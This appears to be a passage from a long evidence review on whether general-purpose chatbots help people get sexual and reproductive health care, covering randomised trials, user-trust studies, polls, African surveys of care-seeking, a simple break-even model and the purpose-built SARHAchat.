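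Lawsuits are harder to interpret because a complaint gives only one side. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The case concerns responsibility for what a chatbot writes, but not sexual and reproductive health. People have also sued over mistakes made in person. The Massachusetts woman sued after a crisis pregnancy center missed her ectopic pregnancy, so an in-person visit doesn't guarantee a competent check.

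Such cases can't show how often chatbots cause harm, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. They are also a biased sample, because doctors write up unusual injuries and lawyers take cases of serious harm. A woman who goes to hospital in time because a chatbot asked about her last period is unlikely to appear in a medical journal or a court record.

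## What users do with the answers

The seventh premise of the argument for chatbots is that people act well on the answer. For the man with the sore, this takes four steps. He has to describe the problem, including that the sore is painless and that he slept with someone new three weeks ago. The chatbot has to make the correct suggestion, a syphilis test. He has to recognise that suggestion among everything else in the reply, and then go to a clinic. Researchers who give a chatbot a complete description and score its reply test only the second step. A few teams have tested more of the process by giving chatbots, or their advice, to ordinary people.

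### The Oxford trial

The best evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), an Oxford-led randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults recruited through Prolific between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in a scenario written by doctors, such as a severe headache that starts during an evening at the cinema. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Most participants did this for two of the ten scenarios.

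The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering. Participants got credit for naming any condition on the list.

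| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named a relevant condition afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

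Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When participants wrote the messages themselves, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but only about 34% of participants then named one. The larger drop therefore came after the model had made a correct suggestion. Scoring may explain a little of this drop, because a participant who read about meningitis but thought it unlikely might have left it out, even though the question asked for every relevant condition.

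Users also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users named at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that a doctor would want to rule out.

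The groups did about equally well at choosing care. Overall, 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to choose care that wasn't urgent enough. Someone who followed the model's own choice would still have been wrong more than 40% of the time. However, the models had to pick from a fixed list, and that format made some models look worse in tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues.

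Choosing the right care usually matters more for safety than naming the condition. If the man goes to a clinic because his sore "might be something infectious", he'll get the same blood test as someone who says "syphilis". The chatbots in this trial neither improved nor worsened users' choice of care. But sometimes a person has to know what to ask for. The man whose condom broke 58 hours ago could wait a long time in an emergency department if he says only that he is worried about HIV. If he asks for PEP, the staff will know he has a deadline.

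### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three would have pointed to the gallbladder.

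The man who described his sore as a "small bump" had the same problem. The participants had the facts in writing and still left some out, so embarrassment can't be the explanation. They may not have known which details mattered. Participants in the user study *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) valued a chatbot that asked for context before answering, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

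Some users limited the reply by asking closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite a yes or no about one cause instead of a list of possible causes. The man's question about an ingrown hair has the same form. The chatbot could truthfully answer "Yes, it could be", and he might stop reading there.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In two others, a model based its reply on a single term that had little to do with the problem. One chatbot gave a user part of an American phone number and then recommended calling Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number.

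In the most dangerous example, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The symptoms in the scenario were those of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. GPT-4o told one person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that the advice to the second person also included aspirin, which can make bleeding worse.

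Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistency because the messages were so similar. But only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is the classic sign of this kind of bleed, so there was a medical reason to treat that message as more urgent. Sending the other person to bed was still unjustified, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

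Users sometimes correct a chatbot's mistakes. When Llama 3 misinterpreted kidney stone symptoms, the user redirected the conversation and reached the correct conclusion. Another user withheld information to check whether the model's suggestions would fit it. Two others described the chatbot as if it were a person when explaining their decisions, and one of them wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Thirty conversations are too few to show how common each problem is.

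The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the human users did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. Results from other tests with simulated users therefore call for caution, including Mittal and colleagues' finding that WhatsApp health services gave in when users pushed back. Real users might push back less skilfully, or give up sooner.

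### Old models and imagined illnesses

The three models in the Oxford trial are now more than two years old. One of the researchers, writing for Gavi, acknowledges the common objection that AI moves faster than academic publishing. In the paper, Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

Better medical knowledge alone wouldn't have helped much, because the old models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had all the facts. A newer chatbot would have to improve the conversation by asking about whatever the user left out and then stating one clear conclusion instead of listing several possibilities. The choice of care had more room for improvement, since the models alone were right only 56% of the time. Many current chatbots can probably do both better than GPT-4o did in 2024, but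 measuring how much of that improvement reaches users would take another trial with human users.

The scenarios differ from intimate questions in ways that could push the result in either direction:

- Participants read a clear written description. A real patient has to notice the symptoms first, and a woman may not think of light bleeding as a symptom at all.
- Nobody was ill. A person who is really in pain might read the reply more carefully, or might be too frightened to take it in.
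- Nobody was embarrassed. Participants had no reason to hide a second partner from the chatbot, and the control group had no reason to avoid asking someone else.
- Nobody wanted a particular answer. The man hopes that his sore is an ingrown hair, and if the chatbot lists an ingrown hair, herpes and syphilis, he may remember only the first.
- Nobody had to do anything. Choosing "urgent primary care" from a list takes a second, whereas a real visit could cost a morning's pay.

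The last difference probably means the trial overstates how likely users are to act, because people who hid serious problems from clinicians commonly told Levy and colleagues that they didn't want to take a difficult next step.

### Other trials with lay users

An earlier trial, reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gave each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Three descriptions concerned gynaecological problems and two concerned the urinary tract. Participants didn't have to describe any symptoms themselves. They chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, saw a ready-made reply from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that works through a series of questions, and then chose again.

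| Advice shown | Right choice before | Right choice after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

ChatGPT's reply made no difference to participants' accuracy even though the researchers had given ChatGPT the whole description, so incomplete messages can't be the only reason people gain so little from chatbots. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), and the participants who saw its advice came fairly close to that, so people don't simply ignore advice from software.

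The comparison has limits. The researchers and their assistants entered the symptoms into Ada, and participants might have answered its questions less accurately. The trial took place in March 2024, so its version of ChatGPT is even older than the models in the Oxford trial. Participants spent about four minutes on the study and earned 53 cents, plus six cents if their final answer was right.

Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used one of the two tools. Some accepted a recommendation because it fitted what they already knew or had experienced. Others felt overwhelmed by too much information, or trusted a reply more because it seemed personal. When recommendations contradicted each other, people tended to treat the problem as more urgent and decide to see a doctor. Asking a second chatbot could therefore help the man with the sore. If one suggests an ingrown hair and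 the other suggests syphilis, he might go to a clinic because they disagree.

A much larger Chinese trial could show whether newer models help more. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials, researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology planned to recruit 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Participants read one of 48 health scenarios, wrote down up to three possible causes and chose how soon to seek care. They then used either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine such as Baidu, and answered again. The November 2025 registry entry contains no results.

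The researchers, whose results have not yet appeared, planned to exclude anyone in the search group who finished in under three minutes and anyone in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. The limits may differ simply because conversations with a chatbot take longer. But someone who asks DeepSeek one hasty question and copies the reply might be misled, and the stricter limit would remove more of these users.

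Basu (2026) notes that most clinical evaluations of LLMs take place in simulated settings. The paper comments on an exception, a randomised trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from their family doctor to a specialist. Those patients were already on their way to see a specialist, so the trial can't show what people do when they have confided only in a chatbot.

### Whether people can recognise a bad answer

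In one experiment, people did no better than chance at telling a doctor's answers from an AI's. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients, and had an LLM answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy. In three experiments, the researchers then showed 300 members of the public a mixture of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and less accurate ones. In the first experiment, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 53% of the time, depending on the type of answer, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

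Participants rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and were often willing to follow them, even when the advice could have harmed them or led to an unnecessary doctor's visit.

However, "low accuracy" covered a wide range of answers. Each physician answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether a reply was accurate, and a reply with one "Yes" and three "Maybes" counted as low. Participants therefore trusted some "low accuracy" answers that no physician had called wrong. The doctors' answers were also short forum posts, averaging 47 words and sometimes containing typing errors, whereas a patient in a clinic can ask the doctor to clarify.

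The physicians put 44% of the AI's answers in the low-accuracy group, a much larger share than experts have found in recent tests using general questions about STIs and contraception. Users of current chatbots should therefore get bad answers less often, but if those answers look the same as good ones, users will have little reason to question them.

People were better at spotting errors in a smaller survey. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. On average, 75% agreed that accurate advice was accurate, and 23% agreed that inaccurate advice was. The share who accepted the inaccurate advice ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache with visual disturbance. Many people have had heartburn and know something about it, which may explain the difference. If familiarity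 helps, people will probably find it harder to spot errors in a reply about an infection they have never had or discussed with anyone.

The survey is weak evidence for exact rates, because an AI tool wrote the exchanges and the two researchers decided which were accurate without consulting a clinician or a guideline. Still, even the better result means that nearly one person in four would accept a piece of wrong advice. An average of 14% also disagreed that an accurate reply was accurate. This can be as dangerous as accepting wrong advice, for example if a woman who needs hospital care doesn't believe a chatbot that tells her to go.

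Warnings may not help much. Some replies in the survey carried a disclaimer, for example that the chatbot couldn't diagnose, and these had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Participants also tended to see the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative. If people generally read replies this way, "this is probably an ingrown hair" may reassure the man as much as "this is an ingrown hair".

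This evidence comes from people who had just read an answer, often without knowing its source. People who open ChatGPT know that it isn't a doctor, which can reduce their trust. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* cites research from several fields in which people had reservations about content once they learned that AI had produced it. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* covers experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. The participants to whom Shekar and colleagues showed unlabelled answers may therefore have been more trusting than typical ChatGPT users.

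Polls differ widely on how common that trust is. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for their physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) reports that about a third of recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey trusted the accuracy of AI health information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Gallup's middle option probably accounts for much of the gap, because people with no strong view could choose it. In a later poll, KFF found that most AI users were confident they could tell true information from false, but the experiments suggest that some of them are mistaken.

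### What people say they did next

National polls can show what people did with real answers to real problems, though only in their own words and for health in general.

| Survey | What people reported | Result | Percentage of whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KFF | Later followed up with a doctor or other provider | 58% | Adults who used AI for physical health in the past year (407 respondents) |
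| KFF | Later followed up with a mental health professional | 42% | Adults who used AI for mental health in the past year (234 respondents) |
| West Health | Used AI for research before seeing a doctor | 59% | Adults who used AI for health in the past 30 days |
| West Health | Used AI for research after seeing a doctor | 56% | Adults who used AI for health in the past 30 days |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | Use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% | All US adults |

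Most people who ask a chatbot about their physical health also seem to see a doctor. In KFF's poll, 58% did and 42% did not. Some of the 42% may not have needed an appointment, such as someone who only asked how the contraceptive pill works. Many of the 58% would have seen a doctor anyway, so the chatbot did not prompt every visit.

Younger adults are less likely to see a doctor after using AI for health information. KFF reports that 36% of adults aged 18 to 29 had used AI for physical health in the past year, and that 21% of the age group had done so without seeing a doctor afterwards. About 58% of the young users (21 ÷ 36) therefore didn't follow up, compared with 42% of users of all ages. Young people are healthier on average, so they may have had less reason to go. But 38% of AI health users under 30 told KFF that a major reason for using it was having no regular provider or not being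 able to get an appointment. Chlamydia is most common at about this age and often causes no symptoms, so people who have it may see no reason to keep trying for an appointment.

Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week, told Swenson and Sanders that she uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether to take time off for an appointment or just keep an eye on a problem. If the chatbot correctly suggests waiting, she avoids wasting a morning. The polls don't measure how often the chatbot is right, and Wilson can't tell whether it was unless the problem gets worse.

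About 80% of US adults get health information from professionals and about 30% get it from AI. Swenson and Sanders conclude from this that AI tools haven't stopped people from seeking professional care, but the figures describe the whole population over a year. A woman who sees her doctor about asthma in March and asks only a chatbot about vaginal discharge in June would count in both groups, and the figures wouldn't show that she never had the discharge examined.

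Users' satisfaction does not show whether the advice worked. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 47% of people who used chatbots for health information found it extremely or very helpful, and only 5% found it unhelpful. In the Gallup survey, 46% of people who had used AI for healthcare information said it had made them feel more confident. In the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs for medical purposes, even though they were no better at choosing care and named fewer relevant conditions.

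Neither KFF nor Pew reports how many people started, stopped or changed a treatment after asking a chatbot. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and individual cases, such as that of the man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide. Kaleva and colleagues interviewed 18 women, ten of whom had made health decisions based on a chatbot's answers.

The closest available survey on sexual and reproductive health covers only sexually transmitted infections (STIs). Digital Watch's *Survey finds Gen Z turns to AI for sexual health questions* summarises this January 2026 survey of 2,520 Americans aged 18 to 29 but does not name the pollster. About 20% had asked a chatbot about STIs, and about 10% had asked for help diagnosing one. Of those who later had a medical test, about 31% said the chatbot's assessment had been wrong.

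The 31% figure leaves out everyone who never took a test, so it isn't the share of STIs that chatbots misdiagnose. A reassuring reply also makes a test less likely. Suppose 100 people ask about a symptom, and the chatbot tells 60 that it could be an STI and 40 that it is nothing to worry about. If 50 of the first group get tested but only five of the second, nearly all the errors discovered will be false alarms, and most of the infections that the chatbot missed will go undetected. The summary also doesn't separate false alarms from false reassurance, which can let an infection spread to a partner.

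### Whether anyone has measured the outcome

No published trial appears to have measured whether using a general-purpose chatbot affects whether people get tested for an STI or HIV, start or keep using contraception, or go to a clinic about an intimate problem. The Oxford and German trials measured choices about imaginary patients. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* likewise describes research on chatbots and symptoms as based largely on what people intended to do rather than what researchers observed them doing.

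Studies of purpose-built SRH chatbots don't fill this gap. Most of the chatbots in the review by Mills and colleagues were older than ChatGPT. The more recent projects in Lahore and Nepal used LLMs, but neither counted tests, prescriptions or clinic visits, and neither had a comparison group without the chatbot. These projects are therefore evidence that people will ask the chatbots questions and that the answers vary in quality, but not that anyone's health improved.

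A larger sample doesn't show what users do if researchers record only their intentions. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 completed sessions from 2025 on Symptomate, a free symptom checker that offered both a structured questionnaire and a conversation with an LLM. At the end of the session, users reported what care they intended to seek. Someone who intends to visit a clinic may change their mind if the symptoms ease or if they have to tell a receptionist why they are coming.

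Diary studies can follow people for longer. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), researchers asked patients to submit transcripts of their conversations with LLMs, explain why they had asked, and describe what they discussed with any doctor they saw. Unlike the polls, this method can connect a particular reply to a particular visit, but it can't show what the same person would have done without the chatbot. People with the most to hide are also probably less likely to share their transcripts.

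A randomised trial could measure the effect directly, and it wouldn't have to be very big. Suppose 40% of people with a worrying genital symptom would normally get tested within two weeks, and researchers want to find out whether a chatbot raises that to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about this many people in each group:

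(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

That is fewer than 800 people in total, well below the Oxford trial. The researchers could send everyone a code for a free test and count how many used it, rather than rely on anyone's memory.

The researchers couldn't stop the comparison group from using ChatGPT on their own phones, and the more people who did, the smaller the measured difference would be. Recruiting the right people would also be hard, because volunteers would have to tell the researchers about their symptom. A man who has told neither his girlfriend nor his doctor about a sore would probably not sign up.

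## How chatbots compare with silence, search, relatives and clinics

The eighth premise of the argument for chatbots is that the alternative, whether silence, a search engine, a relative, a helpline or a clinic, would have served the person worse. Many users would never have seen the excellent doctor with whom critics may compare a chatbot, and the sources they would have used also have faults.

### People who tell no one

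The share of people who do nothing about a symptom varies greatly with age and place. In *It’s burning down there*, Duby, Bergh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,932 girls and women aged 15 to 24 in South Africa, who answered by themselves on a tablet. Of the 1,446 who reported a possible STI symptom in the past year, 15.5% had received no treatment. This was true of 27.5% of those under 18 and 10.8% of those 18 and over. Of the whole sample, 22.5% declined to answer the question about symptoms, so the survey may have missed many of the people least willing to talk.

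*Nearly half of adults with symptoms of sexually transmitted infections (STIs)* (Ogale, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) reports on 962 adults in rural Uganda who had had symptoms in the past six months. Of these, 43% had sought no treatment, with almost no difference between men and women. The survey covered only two communities, and its list of symptoms included vaginal itching and frequent urination, which often have other causes, so some of the people who didn't seek treatment probably didn't need it.

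Shame is only one reason people delay seeking care. *Determinants of delayed healthcare seeking among STI patients in Eastern Ethiopia* reports the main reasons 197 patients put off going to hospital. About 21% hoped the symptoms would go away, 20% were embarrassed or feared stigma, and 20% had gone to a pharmacy. Others lacked time (17%) or money (13%), or lived too far away (9%). Although 73% said they feared stigma, it was the main obstacle for only a fifth. A chatbot could tell patients who are waiting for symptoms to go away that an infection can outlast them, and it could give embarrassed patients a private place to ask questions, but it can't remove the barriers of money and distance.

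Many people do eventually seek care. *Time to healthcare seeking following the onset of symptoms*, an Australian study, cites research from several countries in which 28% to 82% of patients with STI symptoms waited more than a week. For them, the alternative to a chatbot is a late visit rather than no visit, and the chatbot is useful if it shortens the wait.

### Search engines and social media

For other people, a chatbot replaces a web search. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) tested four search engines and seven LLMs on 150 yes-or-no questions. The LLMs answered about 80% correctly, compared with 50% to 70% for the search engines. The search engines did worse mainly because many of the pages they listed didn't answer the question. Of the pages that did, 80% to 90% were right.

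The researchers also simulated two searchers. A "lazy" one believed the first page that gave a clear answer, while a "diligent" one read until three pages had given answers and went with the majority. The diligent searcher made no fewer wrong decisions, so reading more pages may not protect people from errors. But the models were early, a third of the questions were about COVID-19, and software read the pages. In the Oxford trial, which used real people, the control group named a relevant condition more often than the chatbot users did. Most of the control group searched the web or went to a health site.

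Google also did better in *Use of Generative AI for Improving Health Literacy in Reproductive Health*, in which a specialist compared answers about a missed contraceptive pill. The specialist found Google's answers clearer and more accurate than ChatGPT's. Google's required about a sixth-grade reading level, compared with a college level for ChatGPT's. The comparison covered only one question and an old version of ChatGPT, but it shows that a short extract from a good website can be enough.

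Searching is becoming more like asking a chatbot, because Google now puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its results. *Auditing Google’s AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* covers 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. When a results page showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet (a passage taken from a website), the two were inconsistent 33% of the time. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets contained any medical safeguard. In *Can I trust AI search summaries?*, the British cancer charity The Eve Appeal describes searching for vaginal cancer tests. Google's summary listed the Pap test, which looks for abnormal cells in the cervix and is not a test for vaginal cancer.

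Errors from social media can reach people through AI search answers even if they never open the original post. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) covers a report by Common Sense, a group that reviews media for families. The group found that Google's AI features treated forums and social media posts as comparable to medical institutions, and gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence. In its survey, 75% of American teenagers and preteens used AI answers in search results. A girl who avoids ChatGPT and googles her symptom may still get an AI answer.

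### Relatives and friends

Duby and colleagues also interviewed 68 of the young women by phone. Most had never discussed STIs with anyone, and the others had often heard myths. One woman's mother blamed infections on wearing a sanitary pad for too long. Another worried that she could catch an STI by sharing a toilet with a friend. A third said her friends believed there was "no help" for vaginal problems. This is probably the most dangerous of these beliefs because it gives a woman with a curable infection no reason to go to a clinic.

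Friends could also be very useful. Several interviewees had told someone with an STI to go to a clinic. One had felt alone with her symptoms until a male friend told her he'd had the same itching and that treatment would work. A chatbot can give the same information, but it can't show that the problem is ordinary by describing its own experience.

Relatives' advice often came with a moral lesson. One girl's grandmother told her to use condoms but not to have sex before marriage, which would make it harder for the girl to go back to her about a symptom. Earlier African research cited by Ogale and colleagues found that women got treatment later when they first consulted husbands, relatives or friends. Using a chatbot can also delay treatment, but a husband or relative might refuse a woman permission to leave the house.

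### Clinics and helplines

Unlike the other sources, a clinic can test and treat people, but some people have good reasons to dread going. One of the South African interviewees expected the staff to shout at her for not using protection. Another described a day hospital where people walked in and out of the consulting room. A third had gone to a clinic about a discharge and was treated respectfully. Someone who has heard only the bad stories may avoid a clinic that would have treated her well.

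Clinics also get things wrong. Under South African guidelines, public clinics treat STIs based on symptoms and visible signs, without laboratory tests. This approach misses infections that cause no symptoms, and some women get antibiotics for an infection they don't have. Without laboratory tests, a nurse can still examine a patient and give her medicine, but has less of an advantage over a chatbot in diagnosis. In a Ugandan study, about a third of those who had gone to a clinic for their symptoms tested positive for a curable STI. Failed treatment could explain this, but so could reinfection by an untreated partner.

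Helplines avoid some of the embarrassment of a clinic visit and still let people talk to someone trained. The nurses on the Melbourne clinic's phone line got nearly every answer right. Their score may be slightly too high, because the doctors who judged the answers knew which were the nurses' and worked from the nurses' own notes. Some helplines also offer typed conversations. *Using Chat and Text Technologies to Answer Sexual and Reproductive Health Questions* (Giorgio, Kantor and colleagues, 2013) describes a confidential text and instant-messaging service that Planned Parenthood launched in 2010 for young people with urgent questions.

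| Source | Embarrassment | Privacy | Accuracy | Can examine or test | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose chatbot | Usually low | Stored record with little legal protection | Good on general questions, less reliable on individual cases | No | Immediate |
| Silence | None | Complete | No answer | No | – |
| Search engine | Low | Stored record, usually less detailed | Mixed, and the user has to choose among pages | No | Immediate |
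| Relative or friend | Often high | Depends on the person | Ranges from a good referral to a myth | No | Often the same day |
| Confidential helpline | Moderate | Good, if the caller has a private phone | Very good in the Melbourne study | No | Minutes, when it is open |
| Sexual health clinic | Often high | Duty of confidentiality, but others may see the person there | Best where the clinic uses tests | Yes | Hours to weeks |

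Asking a chatbot leaves people more accurately informed than asking no one, and it is less embarrassing than asking a relative. A good clinic is better than a chatbot on everything except embarrassment and speed. Robert Shpiner, a UCLA physician quoted in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026), argues that chatbots attract patients by being available rather than wise.

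### A simple model of who gains and who loses

Suppose N people need care. Without a chatbot, a share s of them would stay silent and the rest would go to a clinic. The chatbot persuades a share p of the silent people to go. It also falsely reassures a share q of the others, who then stay at home. The change in the number of people who seek care is:

N[sp − (1 − s)q]

Nobody has measured how often a general-purpose chatbot leads people to a clinic when they would otherwise have stayed silent, or how often it keeps people at home when they would otherwise have gone. As an invented example, suppose 300 people use a chatbot that sends 30% of the first group to a clinic and keeps 10% of the second group at home. If half the people would have stayed silent, 45 of those 150 go to a clinic and 15 of the other 150 stay home, a net gain of 30 people going. If only a tenth would have stayed silent,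 9 of those 30 go and 27 of the other 270 stay home, a net loss of 18, even though the quality of the chatbot's advice is the same.

At the break-even point, the gains equal the losses:

sp = (1 − s)q, so s = q / (p + q)

With these values, the break-even value of s is 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. The chatbot increases the number of people who seek care if more than a quarter of its users would otherwise have stayed silent, and reduces it if fewer would have. Halving the rate of false reassurance to 0.05 lowers the break-even point to about 14%. In the earlier example of 100 men with syphilis sores, p and q were both 0.5, so the break-even point was 50%.

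The African surveys give a rough idea of how much s can vary. The table combines their shares of people who got no treatment with the invented values of p and q.

| Group with symptoms | Share who got no treatment | Net change per 300 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South African women aged 18 to 24 | 10.8% | −17 |
| South African girls aged 15 to 17 | 27.5% | +3 |
| Adults in two Ugandan communities | 43% | +22 |

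The same chatbot could therefore help Ugandan adults and harm young South African women, even though both groups have high rates of STIs. These results are only illustrations. A chatbot might persuade fewer than 30% of untreated people to seek treatment, because some had probably asked a friend or searched online, and some couldn't afford treatment rather than being afraid to seek it.

A net gain can also hide serious losses. In the first example, 15 people miss care they would have received without the chatbot. They may be sicker than the 45 who gain, because in Uganda people with several symptoms were more likely to have gone to a clinic (1.73 times as likely for men and 1.41 times for women). If each missed visit does w times as much harm as each extra visit does good, the break-even point becomes wq / (p + wq). If w is 2, it rises from 25% to 40%.

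The model also leaves out several kinds of harm:

- **Legal exposure.** A woman may get good medical advice and still create a record that a prosecutor can use.
- **Self-treatment.** Someone who takes leftover antibiotics counts the same as someone who does nothing, although the drugs may hide an infection without curing it.
- **Needless visits.** The model counts only people who need care, but a cautious chatbot also sends healthy people to clinics. They may be frightened for nothing, and they may take appointments that others need.

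### Four people with different alternatives

A 19-year-old student has had itching and an unusual discharge for two weeks. She can't tell her parents, her friends say nothing can be done, and she doesn't know of a clinic. Almost none of the people like her would visit a clinic anyway, so a chatbot can prevent very few visits and is likely to help if it persuades even a few of them to go. The main danger is self-treatment. Thrush, bacterial vaginosis and some STIs have similar symptoms, so a cream for thrush could leave her with untreated chlamydia. But she might have bought the cream without a chatbot. One South African interviewee planned to search the internet and then buy tablets from a chemist. The most useful part of a chatbot's reply to the student would be the address of a free clinic.

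The balance is less clear for a woman in Texas who has taken abortion pills at home and is bleeding. Her other sources also carry legal risks, since the Nebraska investigation began with a friend's tip and many pregnancy prosecutions have relied on information from medical settings. If she tells no one, she avoids those risks but could die if she doesn't recognise a haemorrhage. A chatbot can describe the warning signs immediately. Asking when bleeding after an abortion becomes dangerous would reveal less than giving dates and doses, but the answer would be less specific to her. A chatbot might also give her the number of the abortion pill reversal hotline. A confidential medical helpline would probably be better if she can call from a phone nobody checks. If the bleeding is severe, she needs a hospital despite the legal risk.

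Suppose the man with the sore lives ten minutes from a free, confidential sexual health clinic and would have gone there on Monday. He has little to gain from a chatbot's opinion. If it tells him to go, he does what he already planned, and if it tells him the sore looks like an ingrown hair, he may miss a blood test and an injection of penicillin. It could still help him find the opening hours or work out how to tell his girlfriend. But if he doesn't know that the clinic exists or that it won't inform his family doctor, he belongs with the silent people in the model, and a chatbot that tells him these things could lead him to treatment.

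The last case is a 15-year-old girl who shares a phone with her mother and has a late period. An ordinary chat or search leaves her question in the history. Deleting the chat or using a temporary one reduces the risk, but only if she remembers to do so and nobody sees the screen. Talking to a school nurse would leave nothing on the phone, though few teenagers may have one they trust. Only 4.2% of the South African girls under 18 with symptoms had received treatment from a school nurse. If her mother would be upset but supportive, the chatbot's advice to take a pregnancy test is probably worth the risk of discovery. If she could face violence at home, a private conversation at school or a clinic is much safer.

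### Whether a purpose-built chatbot changes the balance

Designers can try to raise p by making it easier to get from an answer to an appointment, and to lower q by making sure the chatbot asks about danger signs. If p were 0.4 and q were 0.04, the break-even point would fall from 25% to about 9%, and the loss of 18 people in the example would become a gain of about one. These values are also invented, but purpose-built chatbots show how designers might try to raise p and lower q.

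SARHAchat, the Sexual and Reproductive Health Assistant, comes from the University of North Carolina (UNC). According to UNC's *Trust SARHAchat with your reproductive health questions* (2026), the midwife Kandyce Brennan had the idea in 2023, when a patient said she had used a chatbot to choose her birth control. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SARHAchat*, explain how it works. The program runs on GPT-4 and takes the user through five stages:

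1. It asks what she wants, along with her gender and her experience with contraception.
2. It asks about her preferences, such as how often she is willing to use a method and which side effects she would accept.
3. It asks about her medical history.
4. It recommends suitable methods.
5. It checks her details with her and produces a summary that she can download and take to a clinician.

SARHAchat takes the user through stages in a fixed order, and a separate part of the program tracks which stage she has reached. It also uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to draw on facts from a store maintained by experts, which includes the CDC's 2024 guidance on contraception. The fixed order matters for a woman who sees flashing lights before her migraines and doesn't think to mention them. A general-purpose chatbot might recommend the combined pill without asking about her health, whereas SARHAchat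 should screen her first.

Experts reviewed 169 conversations with SARHAchat and 169 with an earlier version, in which ChatGPT received only the documents and the user's questions. SARHAchat passed the medical safety check in 98.2% of conversations, compared with 85.2% for the earlier version. The earlier version recommended an unsuitable method 13 times. SARHAchat never did, but it gave wrong or incomplete information in three conversations. Both versions had documents to draw on, so the improvement probably came largely from SARHAchat's questions and step-by-step reasoning. That fits the result in Nepal, where a chatbot gave many poor answers despite having access to local health materials.

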